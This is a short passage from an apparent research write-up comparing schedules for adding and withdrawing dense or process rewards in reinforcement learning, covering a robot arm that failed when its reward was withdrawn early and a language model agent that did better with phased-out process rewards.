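Adding the dense reward later gave the best score in every task. Part of that lead may come from picking the best of three timings, since each unchanging reward had only one result. The dense reward was potential-based, so in principle it didn't change the best policy, and the differences come from how the agents learned.

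The robot arm scored zero when it lost its dense reward, just as it did when it never had one. The reward stopped after at most a quarter of training, probably before the arm had learned to reach the target. The study therefore shows that early withdrawal can ruin learning, but it doesn't test withdrawal from an agent that has already mastered the task. Phasing out the process reward worked better for the video-editing language model agent described earlier.

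None of these schedules was tested on whether it leads a model to the intended goal, so it is only an inference that the finer supervision must be withdrawn for that to happen. The robot arm result suggests that, for learning the task at all, the timing of withdrawal should depend on what the learner can already do. A fixed point in training can be too early, whereas Scaf-GRPO keeps hints available for any problem the model still can't solve.
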